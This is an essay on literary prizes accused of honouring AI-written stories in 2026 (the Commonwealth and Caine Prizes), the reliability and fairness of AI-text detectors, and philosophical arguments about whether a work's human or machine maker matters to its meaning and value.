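*Granta* had played no part in choosing the winners. Its publisher, Sigrid Rausing (2026), wrote that she had shown Nazir's story to Anthropic's chatbot Claude and asked whether it was AI-generated. Claude answered that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", but that a few oddly specific passages counted against purely AI authorship. Rausing wrote that the judges might have rewarded "an instance of AI plagiarism", and that "perhaps we never will know". She also acknowledged that an AI system's criticism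 of these writers might be biased.

Claude's answer deserved little weight. Researchers had measured Pangram's error rates on texts of known origin, but nobody had reported how often Claude would mislabel a human-written short story as AI-written when asked in this way. Its explanation is persuasive because it sounds like a critic's close reading, but the verdict can still be wrong. The annotators who rarely used language models were also confident in their judgments, though they could not tell human articles from AI ones.

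In a month-long review, the Foundation interviewed all five regional winners about how they worked, consulted the judges, and examined drafts, time-stamped documents and notes. On 22 June, Farook announced in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (2026) that the Foundation was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories". On 30 June, it named Nazir the overall winner from 7,806 entries.

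In Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026), Nazir said that the story came from memories of his childhood in rural Trinidad and went through six or seven drafts. He often dictated to his phone with speech-to-text software, and because he could see only a few lines at a time, he refined each line before starting the next. *Granta* ended its partnership of more than ten years with the prize. The Lagos Review's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize delayed until 2027 over AI concerns* (2026) reports that the Foundation later postponed the opening of the 2027 competition until January to strengthen its safeguards.

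The Foundation did not use a detector in its review, partly because, Farook said, entrants had not consented to having unpublished work put through such software. This is a good reason not to screen thousands of entries, but it hardly applies to five stories that *Granta* had already put online. Farook also said that detectors cannot give conclusive evidence on their own. That is true, but the Foundation could still have considered a detector's result alongside the drafts. The drafts were a different kind of evidence in any case, since the Foundation used them to look at how the story was written, while Pangram had estimated its origin from the finished wording.

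Going by the Foundation's finding, the judges correctly took the story for a person's work, and Pangram's result was a false positive. Mollick's post instead described a machine passing a test.

### The Caine Prize

The second case followed in October. The Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the £10,000 Caine Prize for African Writing for his story "The Blue Fighter". A few days later *The Atlantic* published Vauhini Vara's article "Yet Another Literary Prizewinner Seems to Be AI". Mutsaka (2026) reports in *Zimbabwe's Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI to write his story* that Pangram had flagged the whole story except an excerpt from another author's poem.

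Vara also relied on her own reading. In an interview quoted in the BBC's *Zimbabwean author denies using AI to write award-winning story* (2026), she pointed to the story's many metaphors and to sentences like "Not with anger, but with the quiet resignation". She had run a 2021 story by Kundizeza through Pangram, which classified it as entirely human. She thought the 2021 story was really good, and so different in tone that another person might have written it.

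Kundizeza denied using AI and described how he had developed the story. He answered the comparison with his earlier story by saying that a writer can work in more than one style and can improve a great deal in five years. This is a fair answer, since authors often change their style. Several examples of the sentence pattern in one story do not show that models use it more often than writers of literary fiction do.

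Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the prize's trustees, told the BBC that she objected to treating the result of an AI check as the final verdict, not to using AI to check entries. The trustees opened a review on 11 October and published their findings on 11 November in the Caine Prize's *Press*. The reviewers interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and *The Shallow Tales Review*, which first published the story. An independent digital forensics investigator analysed the metadata of Kundizeza's drafts, four Word documents that represented up to 27 hours of writing and editing. Kundizeza worked on the story from April to June 2025, in considerable communication with the poet who inspired it. The trustees reported "no evidence that the story was produced using generative AI" and confirmed the award.

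The Commonwealth Foundation said it was satisfied that AI was not used, while the Caine Prize said its review had found no evidence of AI use. Both let their awards stand, and the Caine trustees consider the matter closed.

*The Atlantic* defended its article in a statement to NPR (*A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award*, 2026). It argued that when one of the most accurate detectors classes a winning story as almost entirely AI, and all 25 earlier winners as human, it is in the public interest to raise the possibility that the detector is right. But the headline and Pangram's score reached the public a month before the review's results. Kundizeza told NPR that some people still believe the score.

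### The charge of formula

Some critics of the Commonwealth Prize made the broader complaint that Nazir's story had won because literary institutions like postcolonial fiction so formulaic that a bot could produce it. In the Caine Prize case, an accuser cited "stereotypes about African life common among outsiders" as further evidence of AI.

ML Kejera was on the prize's shortlist in 2020. In *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (2026), he describes beginning to worry that the charge applied to his own story, about a Gambian woman who meets her country's former dictator at an airport and debates whether to punch him, so he reread it alongside every winning story since 2012.

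He did find similarities among the winners. Most are literary fiction with little plot, in which characters stop to reflect and often long for someone far away. They also tend to make their subject clear within the first two paragraphs. Kejera attributes this early clarity to how magazines and prizes select stories. The first readers, often volunteers, have to get through hundreds of entries quickly, so they favour stories whose scope they can grasp at once.

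But Kejera concludes that the stories could hardly be called formulaic. One moves backwards in time to tell of an opium-addicted worker's suicide in Singapore. In another, set on the day Britain left Guyana, a mother drives away a demon that wants her baby. A third is science fiction set in a future dystopia. Kejera is only one reader, with a personal interest in the answer, and a critic with a stricter idea of formula might disagree. Still, he reread all the winning stories, which few people who call them formulaic are likely to have done.

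The charge that prize-winning postcolonial fiction is full of stock material also weakens the accusation of machine authorship that it is supposed to support. If the charge were true, human authors would have written most of that material, so finding it in another prize-winner would reveal little about who wrote that story. A critic can still call a story formulaic, or say that a machine wrote it, without contradiction.

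Kejera also cites the researcher Tuhin Chakrabarty, who says that language models take expressions from anywhere and do not follow the conventions of a genre. If so, a story that closely followed a postcolonial formula would look less like a model's work. The argument is probably too simple, since a user can ask a model to write in a particular genre.

### Detectors and groups of writers

Kundizeza told the Associated Press that AI is "in certain ways biased against us". Kejera describes detectors as unreliable and biased against speakers of "non-standard" English. The best-known evidence of such bias is a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University, which found that many detectors consistently classified writing by non-native English speakers as AI-generated. Many detectors then measured how predictable a text's words were. People writing in a second language often choose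 common words, so their prose is more predictable and more likely to be flagged.

The study is now mainly of historical interest. NPR notes that it predates Pangram's release, and that most studies of Pangram have found no false positives for non-native English. The BBC describes a recent paper from the Free University of Brussels that found none for Pangram or two other detectors. The paper still advised treating a detector's result as "an initial flag for further investigation".

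These results also weaken Garland's argument from the high false positive rates for second-language writers. If a newer detector can catch most AI text without flagging those writers, their prose must differ considerably from the model's, and the older detectors were poor at detecting the difference.

But the newer tests do not settle the question for Nazir or Kundizeza, because testing prose by non-native speakers reveals little about how a detector treats literary fiction by people who grew up with Caribbean or African varieties of English. *The Atlantic*'s check of 25 earlier Caine winners is more relevant. Pangram flagged none of those stories, most of which were published before modern chatbots existed, so it does not routinely flag African prize fiction. With only 25 stories, though, its false positive rate for such fiction could still be as high as about 11%.

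Even a detector that treats every group alike can contribute to unfair results, because people choose which stories to check. Suppose it wrongly flags one in 200 human-written stories, whoever the author is. If journalists and readers check 2,000 human-written stories by Black writers and 200 by white writers, they will wrongly accuse about ten Black writers and one white writer. Testing the software would not reveal this bias, because it comes from the choice of stories.

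It is hard to tell from the cases that made the news whether people check Black writers more often. In September the organisers of the Prix Goncourt, France's leading literary award, dropped a novel by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien from their longlist after investigating allegations of AI use, which he denies. NPR reports that all the accused authors in the year's prize scandals were nonwhite. This is a reason to investigate, but a comparison would need to count the white authors whose work people checked and the accusations that the press never reported.

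### How far the parallel with Wheatley goes

Several people linked the 2026 accusations to older forms of racism. The Zimbabwean novelist Joe Ruzvidzo called them a "literary stop-and-frisk", after the police practice. Wakatama asked NPR why anyone was surprised that old "methods of policing our humanity and intelligence" were now being applied with a new technology.

Like Wheatley's doubters, who relied on an idea of what an African could write, some readers in 2026 relied on an idea of what a human being would write. Both groups used expectations about a kind of author in place of evidence about how a particular work was made. The writers then had to prove their authorship, and they depended on people with more standing to announce that they had succeeded.

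One difference is that an AI model could now have written the work. To doubt Wheatley, a reader had to suppose that somebody had secretly written a book of religious verse and let a servant take the credit. In 2026 anyone with a phone could get a competent short story in a minute, and some authors were publishing work that a model had drafted. An editor may therefore ask how a story was written without having a low opinion of the writer.

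The doubts also rest on different assumptions about other people. Wheatley's doubters denied that any Black person could be a poet. Someone can believe a Pangram score without holding any opinion about Trinidadians or Zimbabweans, and can be just as suspicious of a writer from anywhere else. Vara questioned how Kundizeza had made one story, not his ability to write well, since she thought highly of his earlier story. Drafts and metadata could therefore answer her accusation. They could not have answered Jefferson, who dismissed Wheatley's poems regardless of who had written them.

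An accuser without such an opinion may still treat writers unequally, for example by checking a story they would have left unchecked under another name, or by publishing the result sooner. *The Atlantic*'s 25 comparison stories can't show whether the name mattered, since they had all won the same prize for African writing. Researchers could test this by showing editors one story under different authors' names, with the same detector score attached, and recording how many would ask for drafts and how many would accuse the author at once.

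## Whether two works that look the same can differ because of who made them

The editors in that experiment would all read the same story by the same person, with different names above it. Philosophers and critics have long discussed the reverse case, in which the words are the same but the makers differ. Suppose a poet in Nagano goes outside one January morning, sees that someone's sandals have crushed the needles of ice in the soil, and writes a haiku about it. By coincidence, it matches GPT-5's frost haiku exactly: "Frost columns, / in the footprints of zori, / morning light". She has never seen the model's poem, and hers was not in the model's training data.

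The two poems have identical wording, so no expert or detector could tell them apart by reading them, even with practice. Identical wording is also a stronger match than indistinguishability because it is transitive, meaning that two poems with the same wording as a third must have the same wording as each other. Identical wording by coincidence is conceivable for a haiku, though practically impossible for a novel, and a thought experiment needs only one case. If the two poems differ in some respect that matters, no blind reading could rule out that difference.

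### Borges and Danto

The Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges invented the best-known example in his story "Pierre Menard, Author of the *Quixote*" (1939). Menard, a French writer of the early twentieth century, sets out to write *Don Quixote* without copying it. He first considers becoming Cervantes, which would mean learning Spanish, returning to Catholicism, fighting the Moors and forgetting three centuries of European history. He rejects this as too easy and decides to write the *Quixote* through his own experiences instead. He completes two chapters and part of a third, and they match Cervantes's word for word.

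The narrator then compares a passage that appears in both works and calls history the mother of truth. He reads Cervantes's version as conventional praise of history. Because Menard was a contemporary of the philosopher William James, the narrator reads his version as a startling claim that history produces truth rather than recording it. He also says the styles differ, since Cervantes wrote the ordinary Spanish of his day, while Menard's is archaic and somewhat affected.

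Borges's story contains a serious argument, though he was partly making fun of critics. If Menard's chapters are archaic and Cervantes's are not, they can't be the same work, because one work can't be both. Someone who thinks there is only one work can reply that Menard's act of writing is archaic, not what he wrote.

Even if the argument succeeds, it does not distinguish the two frost haiku, because the Nagano poet and GPT-5 both wrote in the 2020s. A seventeenth-century poet who used the word "zori" would have sounded plainer than a poet who uses it today, because zori were everyday footwear then. Borges's example shows that a work's date can matter, but not that it matters whether the maker is a person.

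The American philosopher Arthur Danto extended the argument to things that are not art. *The Transfiguration of the Commonplace* (1981) opens with an imaginary exhibition of red squares that look exactly alike. One is a painting of the Red Sea after the Israelites have crossed and the Egyptians have drowned. Another is called *Kierkegaard's Mood*, and a third is a Moscow landscape called *Red Square*. The exhibition also includes a canvas that the Renaissance painter Giorgione primed in red but never painted on, and an ordinary object that somebody painted red. Danto argued that the paintings differ because they are about different things, while the ordinary object is not about anything. Viewers can't see this difference in the squares, because it depends on how each came to be made and on the artistic tradition around it.

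A title can make a claim about a work's maker. Ai-Da, a humanoid robot that a British gallerist launched in 2019, has made pictures of its own face, which its promoters call self-portraits. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay adapted from the 2026 book *The Problem of Personhood*, objects that this label assumes a maker with awareness and intentions, which nobody has shown the robot to have. If a human painter made an identical picture of her own face, there would be no such doubt that it was a self-portrait.

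But Danto's argument allows an object to get its meaning from someone who didn't physically make it. Carpenters built the boxes for Andy Warhol's *Brillo Boxes*, the 1964 sculptures that first prompted Danto's question. An artist who exhibited GPT-5's haiku as a comment on nostalgia might likewise give it a subject, which would make it the artist's work even though a model generated the words.

### Goodman on forgery

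The American philosopher Nelson Goodman asked in *Languages of Art* (1968) whether Rembrandt's *Lucretia* could differ aesthetically from a copy that a viewer can't tell apart from it by looking. He thought it could, because a viewer who knows that one of the pictures is a copy has reason to think there may be a difference they can learn to see. Knowing this also changes how they look at the pictures now, because they are training themselves to find the difference.

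Goodman's example was the Dutch forger Han van Meegeren, whose fake Vermeers deceived leading experts in the 1930s. Once people knew which pictures were van Meegeren's, they could compare them with real Vermeers, and now even laypeople can easily see the difference.

This applies well to most AI writing. The Japanese students read different poems from different sources, and a label on each would have given them a chance to learn the model's habits. Russell's practised annotators had presumably learned by reading a lot of prose that they knew came from a model. An accurate label is therefore useful even to a reader who can't yet see a difference.

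Goodman's argument doesn't help with the two frost haiku, because there is no difference in their wording to discover. He would have accepted this. He called painting "autographic", meaning that even the most exact copy of a painting is not the genuine work. Literature is "allographic", so any correctly spelled copy of a poem is as genuine as the manuscript. In 1986 Goodman and the philosopher Catherine Elgin applied this to Menard and concluded that he had only written out Cervantes's work again. They thought the same of a monkey that happened to type the text, and held that its copy would be open to every interpretation that Cervantes's own copy allows. By their standard GPT-5 and the poet wrote the same haiku, so Goodman's view supports the claim that origin matters for paintings but not for poems.

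Spelling alone can't quite be enough to identify a word, however. The letters g-i-f-t mean "present" in English and "poison" in German, so something else has to settle which word they form, and the dispute about intention begins with what that is.

### A poem washed up by waves

In *Against Theory* (1982), the literary theorists Knapp and Michaels asked readers to imagine finding a stanza by Wordsworth written in the sand on a beach. You can read it without thinking about who wrote it, so it seems to have meaning without an author's intention. Then a wave washes up and, as it retreats, leaves the poem's second stanza below the first.

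You now want an explanation. Perhaps the sea is alive, or Wordsworth's ghost haunts the shore, in which case the poem has an author after all. Or perhaps erosion produced the marks by accident. In that case, they write, the marks "are not words at all" (quoted in *AI-generated podcasts*, 2025) and merely look like them. They argue that you had assumed an author from the start and noticed only when the wave made you doubt it. They conclude that a text's meaning is simply what its author meant, so a text that nobody intended has no meaning.

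Later in the story, a small submarine surfaces, people in lab coats climb out, and one of them looks at the beach through binoculars and shouts that it worked. You would probably change your mind again and decide that the marks were words, because you had new evidence that somebody wrote them, not because a theory of language had persuaded you. For Knapp and Michaels, whether a text has an author is always a question of fact like this one.

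They themselves raised the case of computers, writing that whether a computer can speak depends on whether it can intend anything, and that their beach example did not help to decide that. *AI-generated podcasts* describes computer-made text as their example of writing without intention, but in 1982 they left open whether computers can have intentions.

*Critical Inquiry*, which had published the essay, returned to it in June 2023 with a forum on language models, *Again Theory* (2023). The forum's subtitle refers to "stochastic parrots", the phrase that the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors used for systems that assemble linguistic form without meaning. In *Presence in Language Learning Models*, Katz (2023) interprets Knapp and Michaels as holding by then that ChatGPT's output is not really text, and that anyone who finds meaning in it is deluded, though perhaps harmlessly.

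The wave's match with Wordsworth is an accident, whereas GPT-5 puts "frost" near "morning" because people have written about frosty mornings. Underwood (2023) argues in *The Empirical Triumph of Theory*, his contribution to the forum, that the success of language models supports theories that treat meaning as the product of a whole culture's use of language rather than the property of individual speakers. Bunz (2026), in *On the Calculation of Meaning, or Doing Words without Things*, accepts that models calculate meaning but argues that the result has a fundamentally different place in the world, even where it looks the same.

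GPT-5's haiku also has people behind it, rather like those in the submarine. OpenAI trained the model to write on request, and a researcher requested a haiku. They intended there to be a poem, but nobody chose to put sandals in it. Other cases involve more intention. In a 2025 blog post, *What is interesting writing and can LLMs create it?*, the writer told a model that its imitation of Gertrude Stein was too coherent, and got back a version that begins "A table is a table is a table is not". The writer wanted less coherence, so at least that feature of the poem was intentional. The poem is therefore a partial exception to Power's claim, in a doctoral thesis on AI poetry, that AI poems are always assembled without intention and that this is their only difference from human ones.

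The view that unintended marks aren't words has an awkward consequence. Someone can bake bread by following a model's recipe. If nobody intended the recipe's wording, Knapp and Michaels must say that the cook understood no words, and perhaps that the cook used the marks as evidence, as a forester uses tree rings. They could say so consistently, but the cook would do exactly the same things with a human recipe, so their theory changes the description of what the cook did but not the result.

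### The case for the text alone

In "The Intentional Fallacy" (1946), the critic W. K. Wimsatt and the philosopher Monroe Beardsley argued that an author's intention is "neither available nor desirable" as a standard for judging a literary work's success. Wimsatt clarified in 1968 that the claim covered both a work's meaning and its value. They reasoned that a successful poem itself shows what the poet was trying to do, but if the poet fails, a critic has to look for the intention outside the poem, in the poet's biography.

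"The Intentional Fallacy", by W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley, discusses a line of T. S. Eliot's about mermaids singing, which may allude to a poem by John Donne. A critic could write to Eliot and ask whether it does, but they thought his answer would have no bearing on the poem, because "critical inquiries are not settled by consulting the oracle". They accepted that poems come from people but denied that what causes a poem sets the standard for judging it.

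Beardsley later strengthened the case with texts whose meaning nobody intended. If a newspaper misprint says that a wedding was "a great stress", it has a clear meaning that no journalist intended. Beardsley also mentioned computer-generated verse, which readers in 1970 could interpret as they interpret other verse. This is the best reply to the beach example because it starts from something readers actually do.

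Michaels, in *Action/intention/interpretation/ambition*, answers that his opponents wrongly treat intention as a private event in the author's head that comes before the text and that readers could look for or ignore. For Michaels, it is a description of what the writer is doing in writing these words. He argues that anyone who sees marks as English already sees them as the work of somebody who knew English. He adds that it would be arbitrary to let intention decide which language the words belong to and then ignore it when deciding how the writer used them. He also argues that without an intended meaning, readers could not be right or wrong about a text and would only be reporting their reactions.

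That last argument is too strong. A reader who takes "frost columns" to mean stone pillars is wrong about the phrase, whoever or whatever wrote it, because Japanese speakers use the expression for needles of ice. Public usage leaves other questions open, such as whether the morning light in the haiku stands for hope. Michaels would say that in the poet's haiku, the answer is whatever she was doing with the word. A critic who relies on the text alone can say the poem is ambiguous, and that critics who like it may like it for its ambiguity.

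Katz raises a different difficulty for Michaels. A student who writes an essay for class mostly intends to satisfy the teacher, and may piece together academic-sounding phrases without holding the view they express. The essay still has an argument that a reader can state, but the student might not recognise it as his own. If human writing can have a meaning that its writer only half intends, it differs less sharply from a model's output than the beach example suggests.

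The French critic Roland Barthes went further than Wimsatt and Beardsley, who thought that close attention to a text could reveal what it means. In "The Death of the Author" (1967), Barthes wrote that "it is language which speaks, not the author," and denied that a text has a single meaning to find. He described a text as a weave of quotations from countless sources, which come together in the reader rather than the writer.

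This could also describe a language model, and some people have welcomed the resemblance. According to *A Portrait of the Artist as an LLM*, the philosopher David Gunkel has argued that such models may bring about the end of the author and that this "isn't a loss to be lamented". The literary scholar Leif Weatherby told Manley in an interview that the models have separated language from thinking, much as older structuralist theories of language did. *A Portrait of the Artist as an LLM* replies that a reader of AI prose does not hear language itself speaking, because a company built the system and adjusted its output to suit the company's interests. That is a good reply to the idea that AI text is free of authority, but it doesn't address the claim that readers can interpret a text without consulting its maker.

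Liberties' *The Birth of the Author* (2026) disputes Barthes's claim that the author is "a modern character". In 86 CE the Roman poet Martial accused a rival of passing off Martial's poems as his own, and the emperor Augustus had already banished Ovid partly because of a poem. These examples refute that claim, but they do not show that a text's meaning depends on its author, since Martial wanted credit for his poems and was not asking anyone to interpret them correctly.

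Liberties gives a better example, Emily Dickinson. She loved the Brontës' novels, eagerly read a biography of Emily Brontë and wrote a poem in tribute to Charlotte. Yet she told a friend that the "I" in her own verse was not herself but "a supposed person". A reader can want to know about an author without using the author's life to decide what the poem means.

### The frost haiku with two makers

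Some of the haiku's properties are the same whoever made it. Both versions have the same sounds and pauses when read aloud, and both present low sunlight on ice crushed by sandals. A critic who finds these images stale must make the same complaint about both. Judged only by their words, the two poems are therefore equally good, which settles the claim about quality for this pair. Readers of GPT-5's version picture the same footprints, although Knapp and Michaels would say that it has no imagery because it has no words.

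The poem's mood is also the same in both versions. Wimsatt and Beardsley advised readers to attribute a poem's thoughts to its dramatic speaker, the imagined person whose voice the poem presents, rather than directly to the poet. Both versions have such a speaker, who stands quietly in front of the frost.

Sincerity is different because it depends on whether the maker's feelings match the words. The Nagano poet may have been moved by the sight, or she may have been bored and wanted to win a contest. GPT-5 can be neither sincere nor insincere unless it has feelings. Holyoak would say that it has none, and Dawkins might disagree. Whether the two poems differ in sincerity depends on the claim about makers, so it would be circular to use the model's touching lines as evidence for that claim.

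The poet's haiku can also serve as testimony. If she is reliable, her readers learn that there was frost in Nagano and that somebody had walked through it. GPT-5's haiku gives readers no reason to believe that any particular frost occurred. But a haiku by a human isn't always testimony. The eighteenth-century master Buson wrote a famous one about the chill of stepping on his dead wife's comb, although his wife was alive at the time and outlived him by decades.

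Some machines, conversely, can report facts. *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* describes a program that turns a sick infant's history and instrument readings into a morning update for the doctor, and argues that such programs can to some extent perform speech acts, such as informing someone. If GPT-5 had received pictures from a camera in a Nagano garden, its haiku could have told readers about real footprints. Its poem is not a report because GPT-5 had no contact with any frost, and a machine could have such contact without being a person. Testimony about how the cold felt, however, requires somebody who felt it.

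What a work achieves depends on how its maker produced it. In 1979 the philosopher Denis Dutton argued that every work of art is partly a performance, and that forgery is wrong because it misrepresents what the artist achieved. He imagined a listener who admires the speed of a pianist on a recording and then learns that an engineer sped up the tape. The recording sounds the same, but there is less to admire in the playing. The same reasoning applies if a poet and GPT-5 produce identical words. The poet noticed something and found a few words for it, while GPT-5 produced them after training on more writing than anyone could read in a lifetime, and much of the credit for its words belongs to the engineers who built it and the people who wrote the training data.

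There would be even less to admire if the model had reproduced a haiku from its training data. *Intentionalism and Texts with Too Many Authors* calls things duplicates if they are exactly alike and uses "copy" for a different relation. In the ordinary sense, a copy is made from an original. The American judge Learned Hand drew on the same idea in a 1936 copyright case, writing that someone who had never known Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" and somehow composed it anew would be an author, and could stop others from copying his version but not Keats's. A court could not tell from the two odes whether he had copied, so it would need to know where each came from.

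Wimsatt and Beardsley could accept all of this. They would say that sincerity, testimony and achievement are facts about the poet, and that a critic's job is to judge the poem. Dutton would include the achievement in what the critic judges. Once both sides agree on which facts change with the maker, much of their remaining disagreement is about what the word "work" includes.

The choice still affects how to interpret the human premium. If a work is only its words, raters who marked it lower under an AI label made a mistake, because the label didn't change the words. If a work also includes an achievement, some of those raters may have been judging something real that the words don't show. Researchers could learn more by asking participants to rate the wording and the achievement separately and checking whether the label affects both.

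### Why readers want to know who wrote it

Readers may also care about the maker for reasons that have little to do with interpretation. In *The Breath of the Author*, Cohen (2026) does not want to know who the pseudonymous Italian novelist Elena Ferrante is, but says he cares very much about the mind he meets in her books. He expects developers to reduce the clichés in AI prose over time, but thinks "the lack of a fellow mind behind the prose" will still bother readers. He allows that this may not matter in more routine kinds of writing.

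Cohen's argument applies to the two haiku even though they feel the same to read. Someone might exchange letters with an old friend for a year and then discover that a stranger has been writing the replies. The replies gave as much pleasure as the friend's would have, but the person wanted to be in touch with the friend and was not. Someone who reads GPT-5's haiku to share another person's morning is in a similar position if no person is behind it. Wimsatt and Beardsley don't address this disappointment, and don't need to, because the reader was not wrong about what the poem meant.

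Whether a work's origin matters depends on what the reader is looking for. A person who wants a few attractive lines for a winter card loses nothing by getting them from a model. Liberties makes a stronger claim, that a novel's origin is part of its texture. It quotes Charlotte Brontë, who called her sister's *Wuthering Heights* "moorish, and wild, and knotty" and explained this by Emily's life on the moors. That life may well explain why the novel is knotty, but a reader who knew nothing of the Brontës could still find it knotty.

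*Fakes of the Future* (Pelc, 2026) describes a case in which readers changed their minds about a text whose words had stayed the same. In the 1760s the Scottish writer James Macpherson published what he presented as translations of Ossian, an ancient Celtic bard. The poems became popular across Europe. Goethe admired them, and Napoleon took them on campaign and later into exile. Many scholars already suspected a forgery at the time, and hardly anyone reads Ossian today.

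Pelc expects something similar to happen to everything written since the arrival of language models. He argues that readers will come to prefer older texts because they can be more confident about where those texts came from, not because the texts are better. Ossian offers only limited support for this. Tastes in poetry changed a great deal after 1800, so the forgery may not be the main reason the poems were neglected. The deception also concerned the poems' age, as with Menard's *Quixote*, and nobody doubted that people had written them.

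Pelc may still be right about readers, because a publication date is the easiest evidence of provenance for most of them to get. A poem printed in 1995, for example, did not come from GPT-5. But the rule would disadvantage writers working now. The Nagano poet chose every word of her haiku after seeing the frost herself, and a reader who trusts only old books would treat it the same as the model's.

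## The argument that the claim lowers our idea of a person

A reader who treats the Nagano poet's haiku and GPT-5's as interchangeable leaves out the poet's morning in the frost. Some critics think that anyone who calls AI output indistinguishable from human work makes the same omission, and that the comparison flatters the machine partly by lowering the person. Their argument has four steps:

1. Someone who calls AI output indistinguishable from human work compares only outputs.
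2. This treats output as what matters when people make things.
3. A person is more than their outputs.
4. So anyone who moves from the claim about telling works apart to the claim about makers has first reduced the person to their outputs.

### Where the argument comes from

Most of these steps appear in the work of the linguist Emily Bender. In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, a lecture to humanities scholars, Bender (2025) defined dehumanization as a state of mind in which someone fails to perceive another human as fully human, an act that expresses this state or implies that another human is not fully human, or the experience of being subjected to either. "Fully human" means entitled to all human rights, equally in possession of an inner life and a point of view, and welcomed as one's full self. Bender's 2026 version of the lecture keeps this definition.

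Bender told the scholars that people who sell AI want them to believe that "what matters is just the text". She answered that the meaning is not in the text. Knowing a language gives a listener only a sentence's conventional meaning, and the listener has to work out the rest by thinking about the speaker. In one of her examples, A wonders whether to take an umbrella and asks B if it is raining. B says yes. A concludes that B thinks the umbrella is a good idea, and B replies, "I didn't say that." By saying yes, B is committed to the claim that it is raining, but whether B was also giving advice depends on what B was doing in saying it.

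She came closest to stating the whole argument in a radio interview, WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*. She said that people do pick up phrases from one another, but they reuse them because the phrases mean something to them. In her view, anyone who judges a language model equal to people by looking only at the observable form of this activity devalues "what it means to be human".

Bender also draws on a 2021 paper by Baria and Cross about the metaphor that the brain is a computer. Technologists also use the metaphor in reverse, describing the computer as a brain. As Bender quotes them, Baria and Cross think it makes people see the mind as simpler than it is and credit the computer with "more wisdom than is due". They add that the metaphor rests on an old way of ranking people that places reason above emotion, so whoever seems most like a machine ranks highest.

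The computer scientist Jaron Lanier raised a similar worry in his 2010 book *You Are Not a Gadget*. When a machine passes Turing's test, he wrote, it may have become smarter, or the person judging it may have lowered their standards of intelligence until the machine seemed smart. He thought people did this all the time, for example when schools teach to standardized tests so that pupils look good to an algorithm.

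### The octopus

Bender's distinction between text and meaning goes back to *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller 2020), a paper on what a language model could learn. It defines form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page. It defines meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, specifically a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intention that a speaker can use e to convey. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i. A system that learns only from text is given many examples of e but none of i, so Bender and Koller argue that it cannot learn the relation between them.

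They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see the islands, but is very good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict how B will answer A. One day O feels lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

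While A sends small talk, O may well pass for B. Then A invents a coconut catapult and sends B instructions for building one. O has no idea what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but B often wrote "Cool idea, great job!" after similar messages, so O sends that. A may accept the reply, but only because she supplies all of its meaning. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller write that O would fail here, provided A survived long enough to notice.

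Bender later proposed a version with a human learner, set in the National Library of Thailand after someone has removed the illustrated encyclopedias and anything containing English. A visitor who knows no Thai could find recurring sequences of letters and guess that they are grammatical endings. To learn what any word means, the visitor would need outside information, for instance by recognising a book as the translation of one they know well.

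The bear example is now dated. Bender and Koller gave A's plea to GPT-2, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!", but chatbots have answered such questions sensibly for years. This does not strictly refute the paper, because its claim covers only systems that learn from predicting text, and developers now also train models on pictures and on people's ratings of their answers. But Bender and Koller were predicting that the octopus's output would differ from a person's, so the example can't help to show that something would be missing even if the output were perfect.

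The catapult example is more useful here because A would have been just as satisfied with "Cool idea, great job!" whether or not O understood her, so her satisfaction is no evidence that it did. The same is true of the readers of GPT-5's haiku. O could still have an inner life. In the story, O is clever, feels lonely and acts on the feeling, and an octopus like that, if it existed, would count as a person in the ethical sense. A being can have a point of view without meaning what it says in its messages, so even if Bender and Koller are entirely right, the claim about makers remains open.

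The education researcher Stephen Downes objects that the octopus and parrot arguments are circular. He argues that if human thinking takes place in a neural network, and not in "some magical place where meanings reside", then it is essentially statistical too. This is a good reply to anyone who uses "stochastic" as an insult. It doesn't refute Bender and Koller's main point, though, because they were asking what a learner has access to, and two statistical learners could differ in whether they had ever handled a coconut.

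### Testing the steps

The argument's first step is true of nearly every experiment on the subject. The Japanese students saw only the poems, and even an interrogator sees only the replies.

The second step is false as a general statement. Many orchestras have candidates audition behind a screen to be fair to the players. The panel judges violinists only by their sound, but nobody supposes its members think a violinist is nothing more than that sound. Similarly, a blind comparison of haiku need not imply anything about persons. Oddi and colleagues, who ran one, denied that it was even evidence of creativity.

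A critic can reply that the panel already knows there is a person behind the screen and will soon meet them, whereas a comparison with AI is often meant to decide whether the person is needed at all. *Does AI Write Better Than Students?*, a Patheos essay by a Butler University faculty member, makes this case for the classroom. It grants that AI surely beats many students at grammar and clarity, but argues that answering the title's question with a plain "yes" suggests that the point of writing is for a text to exist rather than for someone to express a meaning. This objection is right in a classroom, since a teacher who sets an essay on *Hamlet* wants the student to learn to think and has no use for another text about the play. But someone who needs instructions for a boiler does want the text. Whether output is what matters therefore depends on the task, and a person can say that a model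 writes clearer instructions without taking any view of what people are.

Hardly anyone would reject the third step. A woman under anaesthetic produces nothing and is still a person, as is a man who can no longer speak after a stroke. Catholic Insight's *What Have We Even Been Doing This Whole Time?* (2026) states that certain tests can neither take personhood away from someone who fails them nor give it to something that passes.

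The second half of that principle needs more support than the first. The essay compares a person to the baseball player Pete Rose's signature. Even a molecule-for-molecule copy is not his signature, because he didn't sign it. But a signature is by definition made by a particular person. Being a person doesn't require particular ancestors, since the essay itself allows that angels or Martians could be persons. It answers that persons are rational, and that imitating reasoning is not reasoning, just as imitating signing is not signing. That may be true, but the signature example does not show it, and someone who thinks a machine could really reason would not consider its reasoning an imitation.

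The fourth step does not follow from the other three. People constantly infer what they can't observe from what they can, without confusing the two. A doctor who hears a groan concludes that the patient is in pain, but does not think that pain is groaning. Similarly, someone could take a model's poems as evidence of an inner life and still fully accept Bender's definition of "fully human". Richard Dawkins seems to be in this position. He worries about hurting Claude's feelings, which would make no sense if he thought Claude was only its sentences.

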